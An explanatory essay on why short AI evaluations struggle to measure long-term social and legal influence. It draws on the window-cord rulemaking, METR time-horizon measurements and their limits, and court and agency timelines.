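# Why Long-Term Social and Legal Influence Is Hard to Measure in Short AI Evaluations

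## Influence that builds over months and tests that last hours

Developers, governments and outside researchers test AI systems to find out what they can do and what harm they might cause. A typical test sets a task, lasts minutes or hours, and produces a score immediately. This format works well for abilities such as writing a program that either works or fails, but poorly for influence over institutions. An organisation that wants to change a safety rule has to earn a reputation, keep its allies and wait for officials to make decisions, and the result may take ten years to appear. How much a short test can reveal about this kind of influence is an open question, and it matters more as AI systems take on longer professional tasks.

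### A ten-year campaign over window cords

In 2013 nine American organisations, including Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America and Parents for Window Blind Safety, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that sets safety standards for household goods, to ban accessible cords on blinds and shades because small children strangle in them. Pollitzer and House (2013) summarised the petitioners' case for the commissioners in *Petition for Rulemaking to Eliminate Accessible Cords on Window Covering Products*. According to the petitioners, 324 children died between 1985 and 2012, and the industry's voluntary standard would not have prevented 102 of the 250 incidents that had enough detail to judge. The agency asked for public comments on 15 July 2013, and CPSC staff counted 543 responses.

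The commissioners granted the petition on 8 October 2014 and the following January issued an advance notice, an early call for information (CPSC, *Corded Window Coverings*, 2015). In *Commissioner Buerkle Statement on Window Covering Petition* (2014), Buerkle explained that her vote to grant the petition did not commit the agency to proposing a standard, "much less finalizing one".

The formal proposal came seven years later, in January 2022. By then the Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA), the trade body behind the voluntary standard, had removed hazardous cords from stock products but not from custom-made ones, so the dispute was mainly about those. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) describes the more than 2,000 comments, public hearing and 4–0 vote that preceded its publication on 28 November 2022. One of the petition's writers,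 whose daughter had died in 2002, told the Consumer Federation of America (2022) that the rule had taken 20 years to the day.

The Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA) sued two days after the Consumer Product Safety Commission published its rule, according to the WCMA press release *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule*. The court suspended the rule in January 2023 and struck it down on 12 September. Pan (2023) gave the court's reasons in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*: the agency had withheld the incident reports behind its cost-benefit analysis, mistakenly relied on some data, and set an arbitrary compliance date.

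| Step | Who had to respond | Calendar time | What a one-day test could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | Agency staff, the public, the commissioners | Almost 15 months from notice to grant | Analysing injury data, drafting the petition |
| Advance notice | Agency staff | About three months | Drafting answers to likely questions |
| Proposed rule | Agency staff, manufacturers, the voluntary-standards committee | Almost seven years | Technical criticism of the industry standard |
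| Final rule | The public, industry, the commissioners | Almost 11 months | A written comment, rehearsed testimony |
| Court challenge | The manufacturers, then three judges | Nine and a half months | A legal brief, a mock argument |

A one-day test could include everything in the right-hand column but none of the real decisions. Better drafting by the petitioners might not have saved the rule. The agency chose to withhold the reports, and it set a 180-day deadline over the objections of its own staff, the Small Business Administration and hundreds of commenters.

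It is also unclear how to score the campaign. An evaluator who asks whether the rule took effect would record a failure, but one who looks at the products would see that cords largely disappeared from new stock blinds after 2018. It is hard to establish from the public record how much the petition contributed to that change, because the industry had been revising its standard since the 1990s.

### What accumulates, and who decides

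Four things that the campaigners needed appear nowhere in the right-hand column.

Reputation is what third parties believe about an actor based on its known record. The feedback comes from people outside the original dealings, such as an official deciding how closely to check a group's figures. This feedback comes late because the actor has to build a record, and somebody has to examine it, before anyone can rely on it. If a group submits sound injury counts once, officials have one observation. When the group submits its next set, they learn whether it is dependable.

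Trust is one party's willingness to depend on another when it could be harmed by doing so. American product-safety law requires this kind of trust in some cases. The Commission must not make a rule if the industry's voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and manufacturers are likely to follow it. If that trust is misplaced, the recalls and injury reports that show it come years later. The petitioners cited 16 recalls since 2007. Trust in AI systems may need time for similar reasons. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, a 2026 paper, cites a study in which experts came to trust an AI system over time while recognising its imperfections. In that study, consistency and transparency mattered as well as performance.

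A coalition is a group of actors who keep supporting a shared aim although each could leave. Its members give feedback by staying or leaving, often when the terms change. Six of the nine window-cord petitioners (one under a different name) were still filing together in March 2023, according to Public Citizen's *Window Covering Manufacturers Ass’n v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. Alliances shifted much more in another American campaign. In autumn 2006 the American Trucking Associations, and separately the safety group Road Safe America with nine haulage firms, asked regulators to require devices limiting heavy trucks to 68 miles per hour. The Federal Register (2011) notice granting those petitions listed the Truckload Carriers Association among the opponents. By 2022 that association supported a speed-limiter rule, according to FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards;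 Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025), the notice in which the two agencies abandoned the proposal. An evaluator who recorded the association's position in 2007 would have learned little about its position fifteen years later.

In the broad sense, legal standing is a recognised position in law, which includes legal status, rights and licences. Legislatures, registries and agencies confer it, each at the pace of its own procedure. In the narrow sense, it is the right to bring a case before a court, and the court decides who has it. In the final opinion, more than nine months after the suit began, Pan held that WCMA had "representational standing" because its members were companies that the rule regulated. The consumer groups took part as *amici curiae*, outsiders who submit arguments without being parties. An AI system could draft the papers for any of these organisations, but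 good drafting could not have given WCMA standing, which came from its members' position.

### Working hours and waiting months

A short evaluation tests an AI system within minutes, hours or a few days and produces a score immediately. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys tests of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act through software tools, and finds that task completion remains the predominant measure of overall performance. Evaluators usually report it as a success rate, sometimes calculated by scoring each attempt 0 or 1. A memory test in the survey may run to more than 600 turns of dialogue, but memory tests often use synthetic or logged conversations, so they have no live user who could return after a month with a different view.

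Working time is the hours a person actively spends on a task. The "time horizon", a common measure of how long a task an AI system can complete, is expressed in working time. Calendar latency is the time spent waiting for other people, institutions or legally fixed periods. A 60-day comment period lasts 60 days even if a machine writes its comment in four seconds. Officials can alter some of these periods, but the party drafting the comment cannot. WCMA, for example, asked for 75 extra days to comment in February 2022, and the commissioners refused.

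An evaluator can't leave out the waiting without losing information, because events during that time can affect the outcome. Much of the difficulty comes from path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the actors' qualities. The industry revised its standard for stock products in 2018, before the agency had proposed anything, and the agency then based its custom-product rule on the revised text. If the agency had proposed a rule in 2016, the same people with the same skills might have fought over a different one.

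Composite influence is the lasting effect that many skills, relationships and events together have on an institution's decisions. An assessor worried about AI and political power would ideally measure this effect, but a test of drafting or persuasion measures only one of the skills that contribute to it.

### Three ways to shorten a long process

Nobody can run a ten-year trial before each release of an AI system, so assessors have to learn about a long process from a shorter one. They can speed the process up, test its parts, or measure an early indicator. Each approach works under conditions that an evaluator can state in advance and, at least sometimes, check.

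**Running the process faster.** An evaluator could let software agents play the officials, manufacturers and judges, and have the Commission answer in a minute instead of a year. The simulated parties must respond as real ones would after a real delay, and the simulation must include any events during that delay that would affect the outcome. In the trucking case, the two agencies withdrew their proposal in July 2025, almost nine years after publishing it. One of their reasons was that automatic emergency braking had improved and spread, which left them unsure how many crashes a speed limiter would still prevent. A simulation that jumped straight from proposal to decision would have left out that part of the explanation. Because the process is path-dependent, one run gives only one possible history, so the evaluator needs many runs, with a spread of outcomes similar to that in the real world.

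**Testing the parts.** A component test measures one skill, such as persuading, negotiating or drafting, apart from the others. To get from such tests to composite influence, an evaluator needs a list of components that leaves out nothing important and a rule for combining them. The simplest rule treats influence as a chain in which every link must hold. For the five steps of the window-cord campaign the chance of success is

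$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5,$$

where each $p$ is the chance of clearing that step *given everything that happened in the steps before it*. If each is 0.9, then $P$ is about 0.59. The condition in italics carries most of the weight. A component test estimates the chance of success from a starting position that the evaluator chose, whereas in a real campaign the earlier steps set the starting position. A good name earned at step one may make step four easier. Success can also make the next step harder: the manufacturers sued because the petitioners had won.

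Even within a single conversation, adding up scores from separate parts can mislead. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) cites a study of 15 leading language models on six generation tasks, in which performance fell by an average of about 39% in relative terms when the models received equivalent instructions over several turns instead of one. As the paper notes, this result concerns task performance, and effects on other people could differ.

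A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. It works if it predicts the outcome among the people and institutions in question, if the AI system's effect on the outcome runs through it, and if it still predicts the outcome once somebody starts aiming at it. The grant of a petition could be a surrogate for a new rule, but a grant does not always lead to a rule that takes effect. The window-cord petition was granted in 2014, but a court struck down the rule before it took effect. The truck petitions were granted in January 2011, but the rule never got past a proposal. These two cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens, but according to the trucking notice itself, a grant did not mean a final rule would follow.

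The number of public comments is no better a surrogate. The truck proposal drew 7,225 comments in 2016, and its revived version drew 15,638 in 2022. Of the 2022 comments, roughly 300 expressed some support and more than 15,000 stated opposition.

Other surrogates are better supported. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the researchers had reason to expect that attitude changes produced by AI would fade faster than those produced by human persuaders. They found that the AI retained at least as large a share of its effect, so an immediate measurement would not have exaggerated its advantage in that setting. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) suggest a way to validate a surrogate. Researchers first show through experiments with people that a pattern in a model's behaviour causes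 a change in its users. They can then use that pattern as a quick automated test without repeating the slow study each time.

### Errors in both directions

Short tests can miss a real ability. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a student who talks to an AI companion daily for months. Every reply passes a safety check, but the student's decisions and emotional dependence gradually shift. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, makes the same point about one-shot preference tests, which measure immediate quality well but delayed consequences poorly. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) want researchers to borrow measures from the social sciences and follow changes in users' behaviour over time.

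These papers deal mostly with one person and one AI system. Institutional influence also involves officials, rivals and courts, and takes longer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives one week as an example of a long-term study, about a ninth of one comment period in the window-cord case. *CIRCLE* (2026) comes closer to addressing institutional influence. It distinguishes a model's immediate outputs from their effects on everyday life and work, including changes in who has authority to decide, and argues that current evaluation focuses on the outputs.

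The opposite error is to treat a skill as power. Short tests can overstate the skill itself, and *Reflections and New Directions* warns that users may rate a new tool highly because it is new. Accurate results can also mislead. The persuasion researchers suggest that highly persuasive AI could consolidate influence among those with the best access to it or among the companies that build and control it. Their experiment measured attitudes after text conversations, so the step from attitudes to consolidated influence is a hypothesis about institutions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding standard for predictions of permanent disempowerment. Concentrated power is not enough to establish it, and anyone who predicts it has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. In the window-cord case, those means included a lawsuit by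 the losing side, which overturned a rule that every voting commissioner had supported.

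## What AI task time horizons measure and where the trend stands

The best-known time horizons come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit whose chart shows them growing exponentially. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development. The tasks behind the chart are mostly software jobs that one person can finish alone, so a horizon of several days does not mean that an AI system could already run a small political campaign.

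### From timed engineers to a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR explained in a post of the same title that it measured task length because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps.

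METR's researchers first write tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. The set they used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

Next they recruit software engineers and usually time about four attempts at each task. They discard the failures and combine the successful times with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If three engineers succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, estimated that ordinary averages would make the tasks count as about 25% longer. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

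AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each, with the same instructions and the same scoring program. Each run either passes or fails, and METR ignores how long the machine takes. For each system, a statistical program finds the curve that best fits the passes and failures:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the number of minutes a human takes to do the task, and $p$ is the system's chance of success. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A stronger system has a higher $a$, and $b$ sets how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Setting $p$ to 0.5 makes the left-hand side zero, so the 50% horizon is $t = 2^{a/b}$.

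Take an invented agent with $a = 4.8$ and $b = 0.8$. Its horizon is $2^6$, or 64 minutes. If its successor has $a = 5.6$ and the same $b$, the horizon doubles to 128 minutes. The formula gives these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | First agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 96% | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 83% | 92% |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 69% |
| 128 minutes | 31% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 18% |
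| 40 hours | 1.5% | 3% |

An agent's horizon depends heavily on the success rate the evaluator requires. At 80% success, or odds of four to one, the first agent's horizon shrinks from 64 minutes to about 19. Comparisons between horizons mean little unless both use the same success rate.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon mostly reflects a mix of tasks the system nearly always solves and tasks it nearly always fails, rather than an even chance on each task. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one system on one task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs would have done so in only about 60%.

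Kwa describes the time horizon as the amount of sequential human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate. It is not the length of time a system can work unattended. When AI systems solve these tasks, they are usually much faster than people.

### The trend to November 2026

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the main data points on METR's time horizon chart. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

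Kwa estimated that the time horizon doubles every six to seven months over the long run. Recent growth appears faster, with the horizon increasing eighteenfold in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, a doubling about every 3.4 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. A true value of 5 hours would mean a doubling time of 4.8 months over the same period, while 66 hours would mean 2.1 months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

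The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To locate a horizon, an evaluator needs both tasks that the system can solve and tasks that it can't. The tasks in the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals, but only for a while.

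Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that few of the tasks are very long and that METR has more often guessed than measured how long those take humans. In January she had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she still considered her software forecasts much too conservative, despite these problems with the data. Opus 4.6's exact horizon is uncertain because the interval is wide, but the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that Cotra counted as longer than eight hours, and it had solved four of them reliably.

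METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, which is close to what the recent points imply and well below Kwa's long-run figure.

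The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR's employees considered none of the new AI evaluations they designed useful, and the models fell short of human performance at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks bear on AI research, but they resemble political work in that no program marks an answer right or wrong. A person choosing an argument to put to a regulator may also wait more than a year for a decision.

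Training methods may partly explain the difference. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs that pass some check, so the method works best where a machine can check the answer immediately. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch cautioned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check.

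The largest current estimates come from extrapolation. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He inferred this from Anthropic's internal capability index, as Ramez Naam reported in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026). An index score can show that a model has improved, but converting it into hours assumes that the past relationship between scores and time horizons still holds.

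### Work that the tasks leave out

Kwa's January note describes several kinds of work that METR's results don't cover. The suite's long tasks are all self-contained, while most months-long human work requires collaboration. None of these tasks involves back-and-forth with a person, so he argues that nobody can say whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a job alone or with regular feedback from a manager. A system's horizon would look the same whether it was good or bad at testifying before officials or keeping allies together.

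Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. Kwa reports that METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. He attributes some of that difference to poor perception. He puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Domains differ this much at roughly the same point in time, so a horizon of several hours in software can't be assumed to apply to lobbying, which would need a separate measurement.

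Even within software, the test tasks are easier to start than much real work because they require little prior knowledge of a particular project and their goals are usually clear. Lee adds that people in real workplaces sometimes disagree about which task needs doing or whether it was done well. Kwa also points out that task length doesn't always predict success. When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, the models' success rate didn't correlate with a job's price, which should roughly track the engineer's hours.

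Reliability is also a problem when handing work over to AI. Kwa estimates that some jobs are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where errors are damaging and hard to spot. METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its current tasks. It would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, almost none of them faulty.

Kwa still defends the central result. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so moderate errors in the human times have little effect on the estimated growth rate. This is a good reason to believe that AI systems have improved quickly at software and research tasks, but not much reason to believe the same about kinds of tasks that weren't included.

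### Why equal multiples of time aren't equal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by reanalysing METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve, a spline, instead of a straight line, and checked how well each version predicted results on groups of tasks held out of the fitting. Their estimates were more accurate than METR-style ones on all 12 of their measures, although much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

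The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range are hardly any more difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues more generally that no existing scale guarantees that one unit always represents the same amount of improvement.

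Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's estimates. The fitting doesn't use the models' release dates, so the method doesn't force the points into a rising line. When they calculated each system's ability without converting it into human time, then rescaled the result, it almost exactly matched METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. For tasks beyond the current range of about 30 hours, they see no reason to assume the relationship between human time and difficulty will stay the same.

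A much larger study found a weak relationship between task length and success. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026, first circulated in April and revised in July), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues drew more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks. They used GPT-4 to select tasks in which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They then had 41 models write answers, which experienced workers rated from 1 to 9, with 7 or higher meaning that a hypothetical manager would accept the answer without edits.

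The models met that standard 60% of the time. Making a task ten times longer lowered their success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, whereas the invented agent in the table would fall from 50% to 7% if a 64-minute task became ten times longer. In roughly half of the job families that Mertens and colleagues examined, task length had no statistically significant effect on success.

A time horizon is almost meaningless on such a flat curve. Their combined equation gives a horizon of about 100 hours of human work at 50% success and about three seconds at 80%, which is outside the range of tasks they tested. The flatness also affects their estimate that the length of task models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This doubling time is shorter than METR's, but each doubling raises success on a given task by only about two percentage points. Both ways of describing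 progress are correct, but the percentage-point gain is easier to interpret.

The studies may disagree partly because their tasks differ. METR's longer tasks often require a chain of steps in which one mistake ruins the result, while a written assignment may take hours without depending on such a chain. Mertens and colleagues propose a model in which the steepness of the curve reflects how many steps depend on earlier ones. If that model is right, an influence campaign should behave more like METR's tasks, because each stage starts from the results of the last. The scoring also differs, and a worker reading a plausible report may miss an error that an automated test would catch.

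Legal work had the lowest average success rate of any job family, at 49.8%. Here too, the workers judged written answers to tasks the researchers had selected as suitable for language models. The figure is relevant to whether an AI system could draft a brief, but a court could still reject the brief for reasons no rater considered.

### Inside OpenAI and Google

Data from AI companies can supply some of the missing realism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on the use of coding agents inside the company, estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

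The averages cover very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Tasks of the same length at the same company can evidently differ greatly in difficulty.

Naam uses these data and a similar chart Google DeepMind released with its Gemini Argon model to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. At 80% success, he puts the in-house horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He adjusted OpenAI's own figure upwards to allow for researchers giving agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools.

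Naam compares these figures with estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index, so a newer model's score can be converted into an estimated horizon. The resulting estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the OpenAI figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times the Google figure. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's in-house horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

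His choice of 80% matters because the same data can support a claim of rapid progress or of near-stagnation, depending on the success rate used. Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's two bands, with midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. These estimates are uncertain because two bands are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside them.

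The in-house numbers have their own weaknesses. OpenAI collected and published them, and it estimated both the success rates and the human times. Researchers also choose which jobs to give an agent, so if they assign harder ones as agents improve, the success rate will understate progress.

METR's researchers had anticipated part of the gap. According to Naam, they knew that their task lengths reflect the speed of a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. Kwa had also written that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR timed. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Naam also criticises, had warned that benchmark and real-world times could differ significantly. Even if the full tenfold difference applied, Naam's comparison would still leave a gap of three or four times.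 Messier tasks or an error in converting index scores into hours could explain the rest.

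## Court, agency and lobbying records: working hours against calendar time

METR's time horizons and OpenAI's in-house figures don't include waiting time, which can add months or years to a court case or a request for a new rule. Faster work shortens only the working hours, so its value depends on how long the wait is.

### Adding the waiting to the work

A short formula separates the two:

$$T = \frac{W}{s} + L$$

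Here $T$ is the total time from start to decision and $W$ is the working time at ordinary human speed. The speed-up is $s$, so $s = 10$ means the work takes a tenth as long. $L$ is the calendar time spent waiting on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the earliest possible finish. A wait counts towards $L$ only if it holds up everything after it, and work that can be done during a wait adds nothing to the total.

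Take an invented campaign that needs 300 hours of work at 40 hours a week, plus 24 months of waiting. The work takes 7.5 weeks, or about 1.7 months, so the campaign lasts 25.7 months. An AI system that worked ten times faster would finish in 24.2 months, a saving of about 6%. Even an infinitely fast system would save less than 7%, whereas halving the wait would save 47%. The same 300 hours give very different results with other waits:

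| Waiting time | Total at human speed | Total with a tenfold speed-up | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 months | 0.2 months | 90% |
| 2 weeks | 2.2 months | 0.6 months | 71% |
| 6 months | 7.7 months | 6.2 months | 20% |
| 24 months | 25.7 months | 24.2 months | 6% |
| 10 years | 121.7 months | 120.2 months | 1.3% |

A time horizon measures how large a $W$ the system can handle at a given success rate. It doesn't measure how quickly the system works, so it doesn't provide $s$, and it gives no information about $L$. If an agent's horizon rose from 30 hours to 300, the agent might be able to do all the paperwork in the invented campaign, but the campaign would still include 24 months of waiting.

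A group that needs 7.5 weeks to answer a proposed rule can barely meet a 60-day deadline. If it needed only four working days, it could answer eleven proposals in the same period. A tenfold speed-up therefore lets one person run about ten times as many campaigns, even though each still takes almost as much calendar time as before.

### How long courts and agencies take

In American federal courts, the median civil case that reached trial in the year to 30 June 2026 took 33.7 months to get there, according to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). The median time for a civil case to end in any way was 6.9 months. Of the 355,243 civil cases that federal district courts closed in the year to September 2025, only 1,462 (0.4%) ended during a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* (2025). Many others end early because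 the parties settle or give up. A campaigner who wants a judge to rule on a disputed principle can't do either, so the 6.9-month figure probably understates that campaigner's wait.

The shorter figure is also unstable. It was 22.5 months a year earlier, when the number of pending civil cases more than three years old fell from about 261,000 to 124,000, probably because courts closed a large batch of old cases at once. The median time to trial varied much less, between 28 and 36 months from 2021 to 2026.

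County courts in England and Wales are quicker, but their cases still take far longer than any short evaluation. In the first quarter of 2026, the median small claim took 37.6 weeks to reach trial and the median larger claim took 54.3 weeks, according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026).

Writing regulations usually takes longer than either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules completed between 2006 and 2008 in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). They took just over four years on average. The averages ran from just over one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, to seven years at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). GAO picked the rules at random from agencies it had chosen, so they don't represent federal rulemaking as a whole. Five of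 them show how much the times varied:

| Rule | Agency | Years before the proposal | Years from proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund data reporting | SEC | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Light-truck fuel economy | Transportation | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Ethylene oxide emissions | Environmental Protection | 3.7 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| Dietary supplements | FDA | 6.1 | 4.3 | 10.3 |
| Physician labelling | FDA | 8.8 | 5.1 | 13.9 |

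For most of the 16 rules, the agency took at least as long to produce a proposal as it took to make the rule final. Counting from the public proposal therefore misses half or more of the process for those rules. The dates in the table are the agencies' best estimates, since officials sometimes work on a problem for years before anyone formally starts a rule.

Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) summarises a later Public Citizen study of economically significant rules, which generally have yearly effects of at least $100 million. These rules took about 2.5 years from their first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda. Those with an advance notice, which the window-cord rule also had, took more than four years. The notice may slow agencies down, or agencies may save it for the most contentious rules. The window-cord rule took more than nine years from the request for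 comments on the petition to publication, which was slow even for a rule with an advance notice.

None of the agencies in GAO's study routinely tracked staff time on individual rules. The Federal Aviation Administration had tried a time-coding system, but its officials considered the data unreliable. The four-year average therefore combines the hours officials worked with the months a draft sat untouched, in unknown proportions. The Environmental Protection Agency identified development costs of $100,000 for one rule and $780,000 for another, yet the first took 4.2 years and the second 4.8. Two rules can't establish a pattern, but these fit the idea that elapsed time depends mostly on something other than the amount of work.

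### What people are waiting for

The law sets the length of some waits. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, sets no minimum comment period, but Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, called for at least 60 days in most cases. The same order generally gives the White House's regulatory review office 90 days to examine a significant draft. One comment period and two full reviews, before the proposal and before the final rule, add up to 240 days, only about a sixth of the average in GAO's study.

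Much of the remaining time is probably spent waiting for officials' attention. GAO found that managers set rules aside when Congress gave the agency new duties, and that rules with a court or statutory deadline could move faster. How long a rule waits depends on how many officials there are and how they prioritize their work.

In other cases the time itself is the evidence. American law generally requires a permanent resident to live in the country for five years before becoming a citizen. To get a FICO credit score, which is widely used in the United States, a borrower needs at least one account that has been open for six months. A business that wants to register a merely descriptive brand name can offer five years of substantially exclusive and continuous use as evidence that customers associate the name with it. Legislators could change the five-year periods, but an examiner would learn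 less from a shorter one. An AI system can speed up the paperwork, but it can't shorten the months of punctual payments that make up a borrower's record.

### From *Gaines* to *Brown*

A long legal campaign can involve all of these waits, as well as steps that depend on earlier steps. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), an American civil rights organisation, spent decades challenging racial segregation in education.

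In 1935 Lloyd Gaines, a Black graduate, applied to the University of Missouri's law school, which rejected him because of his race. The state offered to pay for him to study out of state. In *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938), the Supreme Court ruled that Missouri had to give him a legal education inside the state equal to the one it gave white students. Missouri could still segregate its students, and it set up a separate law school. The NAACP's lawyers planned to challenge that school as unequal, but Gaines disappeared in March 1939 and the case ended. However good their arguments, the lawyers needed a plaintiff with the right to sue, which in practice meant a qualified applicant the university had rejected.

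Heman Sweatt applied to the University of Texas's law school in February 1946 and sued after it refused him. A Texas court gave the state six months to create a law school for Black students. By the time the Supreme Court decided *Sweatt v. Painter* in June 1950, the justices could compare that school with the university's. The new school had fewer teachers and books, and it lacked the university's prestige, faculty reputation and alumni influence. Texas could buy more books within months, but three years was too short to establish the new school's reputation.

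*Sweatt* built on *Gaines*, and *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) drew on both when the Supreme Court held that segregated public schools were inherently unequal. More than 15 years separated the first ruling from the last. The lawyers could not have brought the same *Sweatt* case in 1939, because they won by comparing the university with a school that Texas hadn't yet created. *Brown* also needed its own plaintiffs, families whose children attended segregated schools. The justices heard argument in December 1952 and again a year later. Between the hearings, Chief Justice Fred Vinson died and Earl Warren replaced him, which may have affected the unanimous result.

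Not all of the 15 years were legally necessary. The Second World War fell in the middle, and another suitable plaintiff might have reached the Supreme Court sooner. But faster drafting would have done little to shorten the wait between one ruling and the next case that could use it.

### Ninety-eight lobbying issues

The NAACP's campaign is famous because it succeeded, so it can't show how lobbying usually turns out. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this problem by sampling issues at random. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, with more active ones likelier to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, ranging from national controversies to obscure matters such as payment rates for social workers in nursing homes.

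Between 1999 and 2002 the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They identified 2,221 advocates and grouped them into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome. They then followed each issue for about four years, across two Congresses, and spent six more years analysing the data, according to UNC Endeavors, the University of North Carolina's research magazine. Their method probably undercounts disputes that take place only in courts or agencies, because the lobbyists they interviewed mostly dealt with Congress.

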